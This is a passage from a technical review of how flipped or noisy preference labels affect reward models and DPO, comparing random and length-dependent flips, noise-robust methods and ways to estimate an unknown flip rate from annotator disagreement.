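That improvement is not very surprising, because reversing every label in a training set reverses what the model learns. A model that would have scored 40% should score about 60%. The poor result before flipping doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, because the researchers had selected pairs on which ten reward models contradicted the labels. The comparison with GPT-4 is better evidence of labeling errors.

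When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, the benefit of correcting suspect labels depended on which validation labels they used. The ordinary model scored higher on the original labels, peaking at around 4,500 training steps. Models trained with corrected or softened labels gave steadier results on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. They conclude that the ordinary model had fitted the noise in the original labels. If so, a reward model can score higher on held-out data by reproducing annotators' mistakes.

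Different definitions of the margin could explain why the two papers seem to conflict. Wu may have corrupted the labels of close calls, while Wang and colleagues flipped labels that were probably already wrong. But this would not explain why corrupting close calls did more damage than corrupting clear cases.

Wu argues that close calls contribute more to what a reward model learns. This is true of correctly labeled pairs, where the loss has a gradient of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.02 at a margin of 4. But flipping the label on a pair with a margin of 4 raises its gradient to 0.98, so the argument doesn't work for flipped labels. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern appeared in both models over several seeds. An accidental swap of the two conditions would explain it, and an unusual sorting model might, but this is speculation. The result is weak evidence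 that errors on close calls are especially harmful until someone repeats the experiment with a clearly defined margin.

### Flips that follow a pattern

Two other papers make the flips depend on features such as length. Both use DPO, so their accuracy figures are based on scores implied by the trained language model, not scores from a separate reward model.

*Learning Where It Matters* compares random flips with flips that teach the model to prefer shorter responses. Xu and colleagues use a randomly initialised function of each pair's features to calculate its flip probability, then flip every pair whose probability exceeds 0.8. They adjust the function so that the desired share of pairs is flipped. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that ordinary DPO kept.

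| Labels flipped | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF, random | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF, by length | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, by features | Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, by features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 13% | 65% | 89% |
| 20% | 97% | 32% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% | 64% | 32% | 30% | 48% |
| 40% | 53% | 15% | 10% | 18% |

The first two columns are the most direct comparison because they differ only in which labels were flipped. At 20%, random flips hardly changed accuracy, while length-dependent flips reduced it from 63.3% to 54.3%. Accuracy was even lower with 10% length-dependent flips, at 51.7%, probably because of a bad run.

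Length-dependent flips are so harmful because they can reverse a pattern across the whole dataset. Suppose annotators chose the longer response in 55% of pairs. Flipping 10% of labels at random reduces this share to 54%. If all the flips fall on pairs where the longer response won, the share drops to 45%, and the labels now favour shorter responses. Flipping 40% of labels reduces the share to 51% if the flips are random and 15% if they all fall on those pairs.

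Methods designed for noisy labels don't necessarily help. Dr. DPO, one such DPO variant, scored 64.2% with 20% random flips but 49.2% with 20% length-dependent flips. With 40% length-dependent flips, it fell to 44.9%, below chance. The paper's own method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margins shrink most when the model's parameters change slightly. It scored 58.3% with 20% length-dependent flips, but with 40% it scored 52.0%, the same as ordinary DPO.

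Xu and colleagues' results on HH_Golden are close to the straight line for predictable errors. The chosen and rejected responses in this dataset are so different that DPO reached 98.9% accuracy without flips. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs flipped, the line predicts accuracies of 89%, 79%, 70% and 60%, and the measured accuracies were 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. If flips were uniform and preferences this clear, theory predicts almost no loss of accuracy until close to 50% of pairs are flipped.

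On UltraFeedback, accuracy was two to three points below the line throughout. Part of the gap may come from the training data, because the model without flips was trained on all 61,100 pairs and the others on a filtered set of 42,400. With 40% of labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B (65.0%) and Mistral-7B (62.1%) were more accurate than Pythia-1B (51.9%), but we can't tell how much accuracy the two larger models lost because there are no runs of them without flips.

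Xu and colleagues propose a version of DPO that learns each pair's flip probability along with the preferences. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH_Golden. This test favors the method because the artificial flips come from the same type of function that the method fits. However, the researchers made the task harder by letting the method use only length features.

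Real data would be more ambiguous. If every label on long responses were reversed, the data would look the same as if people had the opposite preferences among long responses. Telling the two cases apart requires an assumption about how preferences carry over from short responses to long ones.

### Estimating an unknown flip rate

When errors are random, their rate can be estimated from the labels. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* does this for labels from experts who compared the electronic properties of crystals, by checking how often held-out labels contradict rewards fitted to the other labels.

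Distinguishing reversed labels from a weaker effect of reward differences on people's choices requires pairs with both large and small margins. Suppose 5% of labels are reversed. At a margin of 6, labels should contradict the fitted rewards on about 5.2% of pairs. If no labels were reversed but reward differences affected choices only half as strongly, the figure would be 4.7%, which is hard to distinguish from 5.2%. At a margin of 1, however, the figure would be 29% with the reversals and 38% with the weaker effect.

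The researchers tested the estimator on 2,714 comparisons whose correct labels were known from a numerical score, reversing 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at random. They estimated the flip rate from held-out comparisons because the reward model fits its training labels almost perfectly, including the wrong ones, so an estimate from the training data would be too low.

The estimated error rate for the experts' 3,504 votes was about 5%, but 21% of the votes disagreed with the numerical score the researchers designed to measure the same property. Treating the score as the truth would have made the experts look about four times as error-prone. Estimates of base noise in text datasets have the same problem when they treat labels from GPT-4 or a classifier as correct.

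The estimator would largely miss the flips in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Rewards fitted to those labels would reflect the reversed preferences and so match the held-out labels. The estimated flip rate could be near zero even with 30% of labels reversed.

Repeated labels on the same pairs can reveal some uneven errors. In the materials study, ten experts judged the same 200 pairs. If two experts depart from a reference independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other on a share

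e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

of pairs. With both rates at 20%, this is 32%. If they make the same number of errors but all of them fall on the harder half of the pairs, at a rate of 40% there, they disagree on only 24%. Of the 45 possible pairs of experts, 44 disagreed less than the formula predicts.

Experts would also disagree with each other less if they shared a criterion that the reference lacks, so the researchers had to account for the difficulty of each comparison before concluding that the experts shared such a criterion. A developer could run the same test on a few hundred preference pairs, using a reward model's rankings as the reference. If annotators disagree with each other less than the formula predicts, their departures from the reward model aren't independent and uniform, and an accuracy curve from uniform flips may poorly predict the harm those departures do.
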